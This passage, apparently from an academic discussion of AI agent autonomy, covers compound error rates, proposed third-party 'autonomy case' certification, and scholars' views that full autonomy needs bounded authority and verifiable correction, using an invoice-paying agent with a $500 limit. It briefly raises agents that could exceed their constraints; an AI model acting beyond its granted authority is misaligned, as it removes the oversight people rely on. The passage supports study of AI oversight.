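Occasional success isn't enough evidence that an agent can act unsupervised. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time and its errors are independent, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is pᵏ. If version C handles 98% of invoices correctly, for example, its chance of getting 100 in a row right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The company therefore also needs to know how bad the mistakes are and whether it can reverse them.

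Feng and colleagues propose that developers make an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that an agent will not exceed a given level of autonomy. An outside body would test the agent and issue a certificate. The test they suggest starts without a user and adds help until the agent succeeds. The result could be misleading. An incompetent agent would need a lot of help and so receive a low level, but its owner might still run it unsupervised. The outside body would therefore also need to check which actions the agent can take without approval.

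These replies give little support to agents without limits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is well aligned, has very limited capabilities and can't affect anything outside a contained setting. Feng and colleagues think it may be justifiable in a closed environment, or where human involvement would worsen the results. Justified delegation requires bounded authority, so it also rules out a system that can exceed its constraints. Mitchell and colleagues could add that the evidence is often missing. Zhu and Cai themselves find that agents' access to tools and devices has grown faster than the evidence that people can verify and correct what agents do.

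The remaining disagreement is about how much freedom to allow below that point, and the answer can change with the evidence. If version C pays hundreds of small invoices correctly, the company has some reason to raise the $500 limit. If the company then replaces the model or adds a tool, the old record no longer describes the system in use. Feng and colleagues would require the developer to renew the certificate after such a change.
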